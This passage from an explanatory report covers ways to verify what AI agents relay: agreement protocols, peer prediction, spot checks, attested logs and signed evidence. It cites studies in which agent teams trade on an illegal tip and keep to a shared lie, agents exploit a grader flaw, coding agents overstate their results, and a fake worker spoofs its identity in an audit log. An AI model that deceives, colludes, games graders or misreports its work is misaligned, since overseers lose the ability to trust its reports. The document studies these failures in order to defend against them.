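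The number of messages the method needs grows quickly with the number of traitors. Four generals need nine messages to cope with one traitor, seven need 156 for two, and ten need 3,609 for three. Lamport and colleagues show that the two-thirds rule still applies when agreement only has to be approximate, for example when the lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another.

With signatures that nobody can forge, the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors. In the example with three generals, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because the order would need the commander's signature. If the commander signed two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that the commander is the traitor.

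An honest majority is enough if all the witnesses report directly to one coordinator and the honest ones always observe correctly. With two liars, the coordinator would need three honest witnesses. The stricter two-thirds rule applies when several parties must act alike, learn from one another's unsigned messages, and can't trust the party that sent the original message. It would apply if the relay reported to separate agents in charge of the pump, its backup and the cooling system.

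Agents can also agree on a false report. If the relay sends all three agents the same signed message that temperatures are normal while a pump is overheating, they will agree with one another and leave the pump running. Once someone discovers that the message is false, the signature shows who sent it.

### Neighbours as checkers

Requiring more than two-thirds of the agents to be honest is demanding if every agent gains by misreporting. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, assume that every node will depart from its instructions whenever it benefits, and ask how to design instructions that each node would choose to follow.

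A node can depart from its instructions in three ways, each with its own compatibility property:

- Incentive compatibility means that a node can't gain by misreporting its own private information, such as what forwarding costs it.
- Communication compatibility means that it can't gain by dropping, changing or inventing messages that it should pass on from others.
- Algorithm compatibility means that it can't gain by doing its share of the calculations wrongly.

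For a relay agent, these correspond to reporting what it read, forwarding other agents' messages, and working out results such as an average temperature.

Each property must hold even if the node knows all the other nodes' private information, provided that the others follow their instructions. Economists call this an ex post Nash equilibrium. If all three properties hold in the same equilibrium, the design is faithful. A node might lose by only altering a message or only miscalculating, yet gain by doing both. To prevent this, Shneidman and Parkes use stronger versions of the communication and algorithm properties. Each requires that following its part of the instructions is best for the node, whatever the node does in the other parts.

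They apply the method to internet routing, where separately owned networks carry one another's traffic for payment. A network might overstate its costs to be paid more. In one of their examples, a network with a cost of 1 per packet declares a cost of 5. It loses the traffic on one route but may earn more than it lost through higher payments on another. An existing payment rule removed this incentive by paying each network its declared cost plus the value it adds to the system. But the rule relied on the networks to pass on messages and calculate routes and prices honestly.

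To remove that reliance, Shneidman and Parkes make every neighbour of a node a checker. The node forwards the messages it receives to all its neighbours, and they repeat its calculations. Suppose a node receives a price update from neighbour A and sends a false version to neighbours B and C. B and C will calculate the wrong result, but A has the original update and will calculate the right one, so the node's own result can't match all three. If the node invents an update, it has to name a neighbour as the source, and that neighbour will have no record of sending it.

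A trusted party called the bank compares the results at the end of each phase of the work. It asks every node and its checkers for hashes of their results. If the hashes match, the bank certifies the phase and lets the next one begin; otherwise, all the nodes have to repeat the phase. The certificates also simplify the proof of faithfulness, because the designer only has to rule out combinations of cheating within one phase.

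During these set-up phases, the bank can deter misreporting without identifying which node caused a mismatch. The design assumes that every node strongly wants the work to move on, so a restart makes cheating unprofitable. But each restart also delays the honest nodes, and a node that wanted to stop the system could force one restart after another. Once traffic is flowing, the bank instead imposes fines slightly larger than the gain from cheating.

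Several of the design's assumptions don't suit language-model agents. Comparing hashes works for routers because honest ones calculate the same table from the same messages. Two honest models would rarely write the same summary, so their hashes would almost never match. For the coordinator to compare their reports, the agents would have to fill in fixed fields, such as "number of readings above the limit". Shneidman and Parkes also warn that ordinary failures, such as a lost message, could make the system punish a node that hadn't manipulated anything, and careless models would cause many such failures.

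The checkers can repeat a node's work because they see the messages that go into it. Nobody sends the pump relay its readings, so its neighbours have nothing to compare its first report with. The routing system's payment rule addresses this by making honest declarations profitable. The plant would need a similar rule, or would have to give another agent access to the log. The proof also assumes that nodes don't collude. If neighbour A agreed to record the false update as the one it had sent, its calculation would match those of B and C.

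### Collusion and the order of reports

Even a small chance of collusion makes agreement much less reassuring. Suppose a pump has a 50% chance of having overheated, and three observers, each right 90% of the time, all report normal temperatures. If the observers are independent, the chance that the pump overheated is now 0.14%. If there is a 5% chance that they agreed to report normal temperatures whatever the log showed, the chance of overheating is 6.4%, about 47 times as high.

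Adding observers doesn't solve this if all of them might be part of the agreement. With ten observers, the chance of overheating after a unanimous report of normal temperatures rises to about 12%. Ten honest observers of this quality would all report normal temperatures on only about a third of normal days, so a unanimous report begins to look suspicious.

Language-model agents can jointly produce a false account without being told to. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The agents received a public recommendation to hold a stock and an illegal tip about a coming merger. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and explained it to the manager. The manager then asked about the trade directly.

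Across seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Single agents lied about the trade and kept to the lie under questioning in 31.0% of all runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. When the prompts put the firm's survival at stake, the rates were 36% and 87%. Team members often gave the same cover story and supported one another's reasons.

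Nearly all the extra deception came from the extra trades, because after trading on the tip, single agents and teams wrote deceptive reports about equally often (in 90.8% and 91.4% of cases). The division of roles may partly explain the difference in trading, since the agent that gathered information was supposed to pass on private signals as well as public ones.

The teams may have arrived at shared stories without agreeing on them. When the agents worked in sequence, each saw everything the earlier ones had written, so the last could adopt an existing story. Teams that discussed the trade freely also deceived the manager. In tests of one small model with the firm's survival at stake, these teams kept up a lie in 78% of runs, compared with 85% for teams working in sequence.

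The study by Onyame and colleagues shows why a coordinator shouldn't treat three agents' reports as independent if the agents have read one another's messages. The study did not test relaying or the comparison of separate reports. Only one agent in each team explained the trade, so the manager had no other accounts to compare with that explanation.

A coordinator can prevent agents from copying each other's reports by questioning each agent separately and storing all the answers before letting the agents discuss them. If the agents don't trust the coordinator to keep their answers private, each can first send a hash of its report and reveal the text after all the hashes are in. If an agent changes its report in the meantime, the text won't match the hash. Preventing copying matters even more if the coordinator pays agents for agreeing, because copying then earns money.

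Discussion afterwards can still help, since one agent may point out a page of the log that another missed. The coordinator should keep the original answers and ask for a reason for every change. The original answers would also help the coordinator trace false evidence that honest agents keep repeating, as some did in *When Truth Is Distributed*.

Sealed reports don't prevent agents from agreeing beforehand on what to say. The coordinator can make this harder by choosing witnesses at random after the relay has reported, and by asking each one for details it is unlikely to have prepared. It can also use agents that have no stake in the result. If the plant rewards every agent for uptime, they all benefit from the same false report and may give it without communicating.

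Training may make models less likely to deceive. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading. The share of runs in which teams kept up a lie fell from 62% to 30%, and to 15% when a smaller model trained for honesty also guided the larger models' answers.

### Agents that report one another

Agents sometimes report cheating by their peers. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents based on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the agents could use a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the grading program enforced the ban.

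The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the grader. It could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make the statement trivially true while leaving the text unchanged. The grader accepted the result and added it to the library, where the other agents could study it. Within 27 minutes, the method had spread and no unsolved problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter responded by auditing others' work, boycotting or filing complaints.

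This experiment didn't test relaying either, and DeepMind hadn't set out to study cheating. It is still a sign that some agents will report misconduct without being rewarded. But about 60 of the 100 agents neither cheated nor joined the protest, so a coordinator shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as confirmation. The agents in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town also left most crimes unreported.

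Constantin describes a library in which every accepted proof was open to inspection, so the agents who complained could examine a suspicious file themselves, and anyone who doubted a complaint could do the same. A relay's peers usually lack this access. An agent that suspects the pump relay but has never seen the sensor log can only give the coordinator a reason to open it.

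## Paying agents for agreement when there is no ground truth

When the coordinator can't check the source or wait for an outcome that shows whether a report was true, it can still have two agents read the same log and pay them based on how their reports compare. One such method, peer prediction, pays an agent based on how well its report predicts another agent's report.

### Why paying for a match can punish honesty

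The simplest scheme pays each agent 1 if their reports match. In the earlier example, the relay and the witness report independently on whether the pump overheated, and each is right 90% of the time. If the pump overheats on half of all days and the relay sees overheating, the probability that the witness reports it too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the relay does best by reporting what it saw.

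The scheme fails if the pump overheats on only one day in 20. Because the relay can make mistakes, when it sees overheating there is only a 32% chance that the pump really overheated, and a 36% chance that the witness will report overheating. So the relay would earn 0.36 on average for an honest warning and 0.64 for reporting normal temperatures.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem in online reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for matching the next review would discourage an honest complaint.

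### Scoring a report as a forecast

In their solution, the coordinator turns each agent's report into a forecast of the other agent's report and scores the forecast. This requires a common prior, meaning the coordinator and the agents agree on how often the pump overheats and how accurate each agent is. What an agent sees in the log is its private signal. The two agents' signals are correlated because both depend on the same pump, so what the relay saw helps predict what the witness will report.

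If overheating occurs on one day in 20, the witness will report it 35.7% of the time when the relay saw overheating and 10.5% of the time when the relay saw normal temperatures. The coordinator picks the forecast that matches the relay's report, then pays the relay the natural logarithm of the probability that forecast gave to the witness's actual report.

| Relay's report | Forecast chance that the witness reports overheating | Score if the witness reports overheating | Score if the witness reports normal |
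|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 35.7% | −1.03 | −0.44 |
| Normal | 10.5% | −2.26 | −0.11 |

A relay that saw overheating and says so can expect

0.357 × (−1.03) + 0.643 × (−0.44) ≈ −0.65.

If it reports normal temperatures, it can expect

0.357 × (−2.26) + 0.643 × (−0.11) ≈ −0.88.

Honesty also does better when the relay saw normal temperatures, scoring −0.34 compared with −0.50 for dishonesty. The logarithmic rule is one of several strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the highest average score only by giving its true probabilities. An honest report leads the coordinator to the forecast that the relay believes. The relay doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it trusts the coordinator to calculate correctly.

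This reasoning assumes that the witness is honest. It applies equally to the witness if the relay is honest, so truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

The coordinator can add a fixed sum to every score to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores to make honesty worth the effort. Against an honest witness, an honest relay averages −0.38, while a relay that never opens the log and always reports normal temperatures averages −0.41. If reading the log costs the relay 1, the coordinator must multiply the scores by about 32 to make reading worthwhile. Miller and colleagues also scale up scores to offset conflicts of interest. If hiding overheating earned the relay an extra 10 in uptime reward, a multiplier of about 45 would cancel the gain.

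The common prior is a demanding assumption. Suppose the relay knows that this witness tends to miss short spikes, but the coordinator doesn't. The coordinator's forecast will then differ from the relay's, and the relay may gain by slightly distorting its report. Miller and colleagues suggest letting agents report such knowledge separately, so that the coordinator can use it in the forecast.

Every agent also needs a peer. If the coordinator scores each agent against the next one to report, the last agent has no peer and so no reason to take care. The agent before it then has an unreliable peer, and each earlier agent can lose its incentive in turn, back to the first. The coordinator can prevent this by arranging the last few agents in a ring, scoring each against the next and the last against the first, and keeping their reports secret until all are in.

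### Agreeing on nothing

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule out other equilibria. Under the simple scheme that pays 1 for a match, with overheating on half of all days, two honest agents match 82% of the time and earn 0.82 each on average. If both always say "all clear" without opening the log, they match every time and earn 1 each. Neither can gain by becoming honest alone, because its reports would then match the other agent's "all clear" only half the time.

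An equilibrium of this kind is uninformative, because the reports no longer depend on what the agents saw. The logarithmic score doesn't remove it. If overheating occurs on one day in 20, two agents that always report normal temperatures score −0.11 each, while two honest agents average −0.38. If the plant also rewarded both agents for uptime, "all clear" would be an obvious answer for them to settle on.

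*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a repair for settings where agents judge many similar things, as online workers often do when they decide whether images are offensive, or students when they grade one another's work. Suppose the relay and the witness both report on pump A, while only the relay reports on pump B and only the witness on pump C. The coordinator pays 1 if their reports on A match, then deducts 1 if the relay's report on B matches the witness's report on C. A match between reports on different pumps gives no information about either pump, so the deduction offsets the reward for agreement that would have occurred anyway.

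| What both agents do | Average pay for matching | Average deduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always say "all clear" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more than careful, honest reporting. Reporting the opposite pays the same, but they consider it too unnatural and risky to arise in practice.

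The proof applies to yes-or-no facts and assumes that each agent has several tasks that look alike before it starts, including some that its peer doesn't share. It also assumes that a careful agent is right more than half the time, and that the agents don't know which agents the coordinator will compare them with, so that they can't collude.

Honest agents also earn little under the correction when the important event is rare. If each pump overheats on one day in 20, honest reports on different pumps match 76% of the time, and an honest agent earns only 0.06. The coordinator would have to make payments about five times as large to give the same incentive as before.

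Even a few trusted agents that always report honestly can stop guessing by everyone else from being an equilibrium, because any agent's peer might be one of them. The coordinator doesn't need to know which agents are trustworthy. But the incentive to read the log may be tiny. With a 1% chance of a trusted peer, an agent surrounded by guessers gains 0.0032 on average by reading the log, so if reading costs 1, the coordinator must multiply the payments by more than 300.

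### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free-form answers from language models. Several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, helps score them. In each round, one participant's answer serves as the source and another's as the target. The expert estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

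ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If the answer lowers it from 10% to 5%, the source scores about −0.69. Every participant takes each role in turn, and the researchers average each participant's scores as a source. The expert only has to judge how much one answer helps predict another, so it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

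The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. For the training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, and it worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

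Peer prediction did best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. It still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, while a model that judged answers directly did worse than chance at spotting deceptive participants five to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on the witness more than a capable juror who can work out the answer alone, so honest testimony helps them more and misleading testimony does them more damage.

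A stronger expert can make the scores misleading. The next table shows how closely each method's scores tracked whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Zero means no relationship, and a negative value means wrong answers tended to score higher.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
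| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The values are low partly because this measure compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no fact. A coordinator with a strong judge would do better to ask the judge directly. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics but −0.56 for general knowledge.

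Size wasn't the only factor. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive version on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion, and 74% when it was the same size as the participant. A coordinator would need to test possible experts on questions with known answers before relying on one.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior, honest answering is an equilibrium that rewards every participant at least as much as any other equilibrium. When their priors differ, a weaker version of the result holds if there are enough participants and experts. The proofs don't cover collusion, which can make deception more rewarding than honesty. In experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half the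 group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### The problem of cheap shared signals

Proofs that honest reporting earns agents the most usually assume that agents can base their reports only on the fact of interest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that this is rarely true. Students who grade an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance. If they all grade on those, they will agree without reading the essay.

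Suppose the relay and the witness both report overheating whenever a pump's serial number is even. Their reports on the same pump always match, and their reports on different pumps match half the time. After Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction, each agent earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without opening a log, compared with 0.32 for reporting honestly.

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable for any scheme that uses only the agents' reports and works without prior knowledge of how their observations are distributed. Two signals can have the same statistical pattern even if one takes effort to obtain and the other is free. The coordinator sees the same kind of reports whichever signal the agents use, so it has to pay the same on average, and the agents save effort by using the free one. Every such scheme therefore has settings in which all the agents would be better off if none of them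 did the work.

Trusted agents help much less when a low-effort signal is available. If everyone else follows the serial numbers, an agent gains by reading the log only if its peer is a trusted agent at least 61% of the time, even when reading takes no effort. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a tiny chance of a trusted peer is enough because the lazy agents guess independently.

### Why spot checks alone can be better

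If the coordinator can sometimes obtain the truth, it might use peer prediction for the reports it doesn't check. Gao and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme that rewards agreement with the truth on checked reports and pays a fixed sum for the rest. They found that the simpler scheme needs no more checks, and often fewer.

Suppose the coordinator opens the log for a share q of the pumps, and reading a log costs the relay 1. The coordinator also applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction to checks, and multiplies all scores by 20. An honest relay is right 90% of the time, so a check earns it 20 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8 on average. A relay that follows serial numbers earns nothing from a check. With spot checks alone, reading the log is worthwhile if 8q is at least 1, so the coordinator must check at least 12.5% of reports.

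If the coordinator also uses peer prediction for the remaining reports, two honest agents earn 20 × 0.32 = 6.4 each when there is no check, while two agents that follow serial numbers earn 10. For honesty to pay at least as well,

8q + 6.4(1 − q) − 1 ≥ 10(1 − q),

so q must be about 40%. Smaller peer-prediction payments would bring this closer to 12.5%, but never below it, because every such payment adds more to the value of following serial numbers than to the value of honesty.

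Spot checks also give a stronger guarantee. They make honesty the relay's best choice whatever the other agents do, whereas peer prediction can at best make honesty the most rewarding choice for the group. Gao and colleagues prove the result for every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of, under these premises:

- The coordinator can get trusted reports on some items. These may contain errors, but they must be unbiased.
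- The agents share a free signal that they can use to coordinate.
- An agent that is certain to be checked would find careful work worth the effort.
- The chance of a check doesn't depend on what the agents report.
- The coordinator wants to minimise checks and doesn't mind how much it pays the agents.

The last premise is the easiest to dispute. Dasgupta and Ghosh call random checks very wasteful at the scale needed, because a buyer of crowd work can verify only a tiny fraction of it. But as with penalties, higher stakes reduce the number of checks needed. A multiplier of 200 instead of 20 would cut the share checked in the example to 1.25%. If payments are capped at a low level and checks are expensive, relying on spot checks alone may not be feasible, and peer prediction could still be useful despite its weaker guarantee.

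Gao and colleagues describe another scheme that could save checks. It arranges students in a tree, with trusted graders checking only the top layer and peer prediction covering the layers below. If the top layer has a strong enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium. But each student must know which layer they are in, and the comparison with spot checks doesn't cover schemes that treat agents differently in this way.

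Spot checks have some practical support. Gao and colleagues had earlier introduced a grading system that used spot checks without peer prediction, and they report that it worked well over three years in a large class.

### What this means for relays

Peer prediction needs a peer whose observations are related to the relay's, and a sole observer has none. If the coordinator scores the relay against an agent that watches an unrelated machine, the relay's observations don't help predict that agent's reports. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, notes that when an agent's own observation has no bearing on the score, a constant answer scores at least as well as an honest one.

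An agent that reads only the relay's message is not a useful peer either. Suppose the coordinator scores the relay against the summariser, which accurately repeats whatever the relay writes. Their reports always match, whether the relay read the log or made the readings up. If half the pumps overheat, an honest relay earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the correction. A relay that falsely reports the other half as overheating earns the same, so even a small uptime reward could determine which pumps it reports as overheating.

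If a witness with access to the log can also see the relay's message, it can earn the full payment for agreement by copying that message. Like a serial number, the message is a shared signal that takes no effort to obtain. Miller and colleagues describe a related problem with "Yes Men", who report what they expect the boss to say. The scoring rule Miller and colleagues propose can't fully separate what such an agent saw from what it expects its peer to report. Rewards based on results can also encourage copying. According to *PROVE* (2026), language-model agents rewarded this way drift towards accepting a peer's work without evidence, and this tendency is stronger when the peer is right more often.

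Sealing the reports prevents such copying, but it doesn't stop agents from basing their reports on a serial number they can all see. If the coordinator can open the log itself, spot checks are simpler and give the relay a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on the witness. Peer prediction is more useful when several agents can read something the coordinator will never see, such as a gauge that doesn't store its readings. Even then, it can reward the relay only for facts that its peers could also observe. A hot reading that only the relay saw would not help it predict anyone else's report.

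## Logs and signatures as evidence for a relayed claim

When an agent works alone, the coordinator cannot compare its report with another agent's. But the agent usually leaves records of its work, such as the commands it ran and their output. A coordinator that has these records can check each claim in the agent's report against them. The best evidence on how well this works comes from programming agents, because some developers publish complete logs of the agents' sessions.

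### Comparing reports with work records

Developers often catch coding agents misreporting their own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its work. Problems became less frequent overall during the period studied, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

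Those figures leave out misreports that no developer noticed. To look for these, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with the records made before each report. It defined an unfaithful claim as a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

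One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported it for the version of the work and the conditions it described. It was unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if it clearly claimed more than they showed. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. If the evidence was missing or couldn't show the state of the work at the time, the researchers left the claim unresolved. Reports with unresolved claims stayed in the total of 435, so the true share of unfaithful reports may be higher than 37%.

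To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. In each case, a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. For 56 of the 395 claims in these cases, the records were not enough to determine what state the work had been in, which left 339 to classify.

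| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong branch of the project. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented an untested guess about why a program was silent as the established cause. |
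| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "healthy" on the strength of a check on an older one. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one type. These proportions may not hold for misreports in general, since the sample includes only cases where a developer noticed the problem and the agent admitted it.

Most of these claims exaggerated real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the agent did upload its changes. A coordinator that only checked that the reported actions happened would therefore miss many unfaithful reports. For example, the pump relay could truthfully report that it had searched the sensor log and found no overheating, even though it had searched yesterday's log.

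In another case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung at the next attempt. A faithful report would have said that the plugin worked with the stand-in but was still untested in the real program.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which prompts the language model GPT-6 Astra with the report, the earlier records and a set of checks based on the four types of claim. They compared it with the same model given the same report and records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

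| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

FaithDetector's headline macro-F1 of 93.06% is the average of its F1 for faithful claims (97.21%) and its F1 for unfaithful claims (88.91%). It is therefore higher than the detector's score on unfaithful claims, which a coordinator most wants to find. The detector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in 11 of its alarms is false.

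In one false alarm, FaithDetector rejected a claim that installing some software had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. They scored the detector against their own labels and acknowledge that it may share some of their errors. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the results may not apply to private company projects.

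A coordinator with a record of what the pump relay read could use such a detector to compare the relay's reports with that record. The comparison would be unreliable if the relay could edit the record.

### Who writes the log

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that current monitoring products have this weakness because they collect their records from inside the agent's process or its operator's systems. A faulty or compromised agent can omit, change or invent entries, and an operator can rewrite them before the agent's owner sees them. If the pump relay kept its own log, it could record 100 normal readings and then write a report that matched the log.

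The sender creates a digital signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the message is true, so a signed report that the pump didn't overheat can still be false.

To support the claim, the coordinator needs an attested record, which is a log entry written by a party other than the agent making the claim. That party must also know which agent it is dealing with. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) reports what happened in a clinical research system when the party writing the log did not know this.

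The system kept each agent in its own isolated environment and sent all messages between agents through a central service. The service checked each message against a list of permitted routes and recorded it in a ledger. Alzahrani and Alaskar then ran a script that behaved like a compromised worker agent.

The isolation blocked all 500 attempts to bypass the service or break its routing rules. The ledger was much less reliable, because the service took the sender's name from the message itself. When the worker named a reviewer agent as the sender, the service logged the message under the reviewer's name in all 100 attempts. When the worker read another agent's messages, the service logged nothing. An investigator who relied on this ledger would have blamed the reviewer for the worker's messages.

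The system had passed its own tests before the study, but those tests checked only that it worked as designed. Whoever installs a log for the pump relay should also test the log with an agent that deliberately misuses it.

To fix the problem, Alzahrani and Alaskar gave each agent a secret token and gave only the message service the record of which token belonged to which agent. The service now rejects a message if the token doesn't match the named sender, and it logs the true caller beside the claimed name. It also rejects repeated requests, lets agents read only their own messages, and hides the ledger from them.

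The new version blocked all 1,200 attempts and logged every refused request under the right agent, or as unauthenticated if the request had no token. The changes to the service took about 80 lines of code. A short message now takes a median of 0.53 milliseconds longer than one sent directly, up from 0.29.

The test used two agents and a fixed set of attacks, with no language model, and it assumed that the message service was trustworthy. Authenticated identities also don't make a message true. The worker could send a false result under its own name, and the ledger would accurately record that the worker sent it.

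### Attaching evidence to a claim

Ghosh (2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol in which an agent attaches attested records to its claims. For example, a programming agent might tell a deployment agent that "the tests passed". PCM adds two parties that the programming agent can't control. A signer holds the keys and writes the log, and an executor runs commands on the agent's behalf.

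1. The agent asks to run a test command. The signer decides whether to allow it and logs the decision with a keyed hash of the command.
2. The executor runs the command and reports the result to the signer, which logs it as attested.
3. The signer signs a checkpoint, a short summary that fixes the contents of the log up to that point.
4. The agent writes its message, including the exact command it claims to have run. It attaches the log entries for the decision and the result, with proof that both are in the log. It also reveals what it needs to for the receiver to match the command to the keyed hash.
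5. The signer signs the whole message in the agent's name, without judging whether the claim is true.
6. The deployment agent checks the signatures, the proofs, and whether the entries support the claim. It already has the signer's public key, so it doesn't have to contact anyone.

The agent could also run the tests itself and tell the signer that they passed. The signer would log this too, but as the agent's own report. The signer labels each entry by checking who submitted it, so the agent can't make its own report look attested.

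The log is append-only, meaning the signer adds entries but never changes or removes them. An inclusion proof lets the receiver confirm that an entry is in the log without seeing the other entries. The proof relies on a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the signer hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, is left. The root goes into the signed checkpoint.

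Suppose the log has eight entries and the test result is the third. Let h3 be the hash of that entry and h12 the combined hash of the first two. The agent supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The receiver hashes the third entry itself to get h3, then calculates

h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678),

where H is the hash function. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log exactly as the signer wrote it. Changing a single character of the entry would produce a different root. The proof stays short even for a large log, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A log with a million entries needs 20.

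The receiver then marks the claim proven if attested records establish it, unproven if the evidence is missing or inconclusive, and failed if the claim is malformed or the attached evidence is invalid or doesn't support it.

| What the receiver finds | Result for "the tests passed" |
|---|---|
| An attested entry shows that this exact command ran and succeeded | Proven |
| The message has no evidence attached | Unproven |
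| The only matching result is the agent's own report | Unproven |
| An attested entry shows that the command ran and failed | Failed |
| None of the attached entries matches the command | Failed |
| An attached entry differs from the one in the log | Failed |
| The command could report success even if the tests failed | Failed |

The last row covers commands such as "pytest || true", which runs the tests but succeeds even if they fail. An honest executor would log this command as a success, so PCM accepts only a single, plain command that starts with one of 42 known ways of running tests. Some of those commands have options that make them report success without running any tests, so the receiver has to compare the command with the ones it is willing to rely on.

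A receiver rejects any message with a claim that fails its check, and treats an unproven claim as only the sender's word. This distinction protects honest agents that have no evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the receiver marked all 60 unproven and rejected none.

### How PCM performed

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, such as invented events, altered records and expired permissions. The labels came from what had happened, so a claim that tests passed counted as true only if the latest run had passed. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 unproven and accepted 10.

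| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 712 |
| The signature on the message | 643 |
| Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| The full PCM rules | 10 |

The third row is Ghosh's model of SCITT, a standard for logging signed statements. It lets through so many lies partly because a sender can attach a genuine record unrelated to the claim. Most of PCM's advantage comes from exact rules about which records support which claims.

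All ten accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the tests had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten. The records were genuine, but PCM proves only that an event occurred, not that its result still holds. The agent that called a new version "healthy" after a check on an older one made a similar error.

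A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence that is too old or predates the last change to the code. If the receiver has the file, it can compare the contents directly. Ghosh also plans to have the executor record which version of the code it tested. For the pump, an attested record of normal temperatures at nine o'clock would be weak support for a claim made at noon.

The 1.4% acceptance rate would probably be higher for new kinds of lies. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test. In an earlier round, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those 23 did not involve stale evidence. Ghosh then fixed the flaws these lies exposed and repeated the test with more messages.

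Honest agents proved 76 of their 78 claims. In the other two cases, an agent had reached a website that returned an error, and PCM wrongly counted the error as a failure to reach the site. Checking a message took about a millisecond. A message with a claim about tests was typically 4.2 kilobytes, about nine times its size without the proof.

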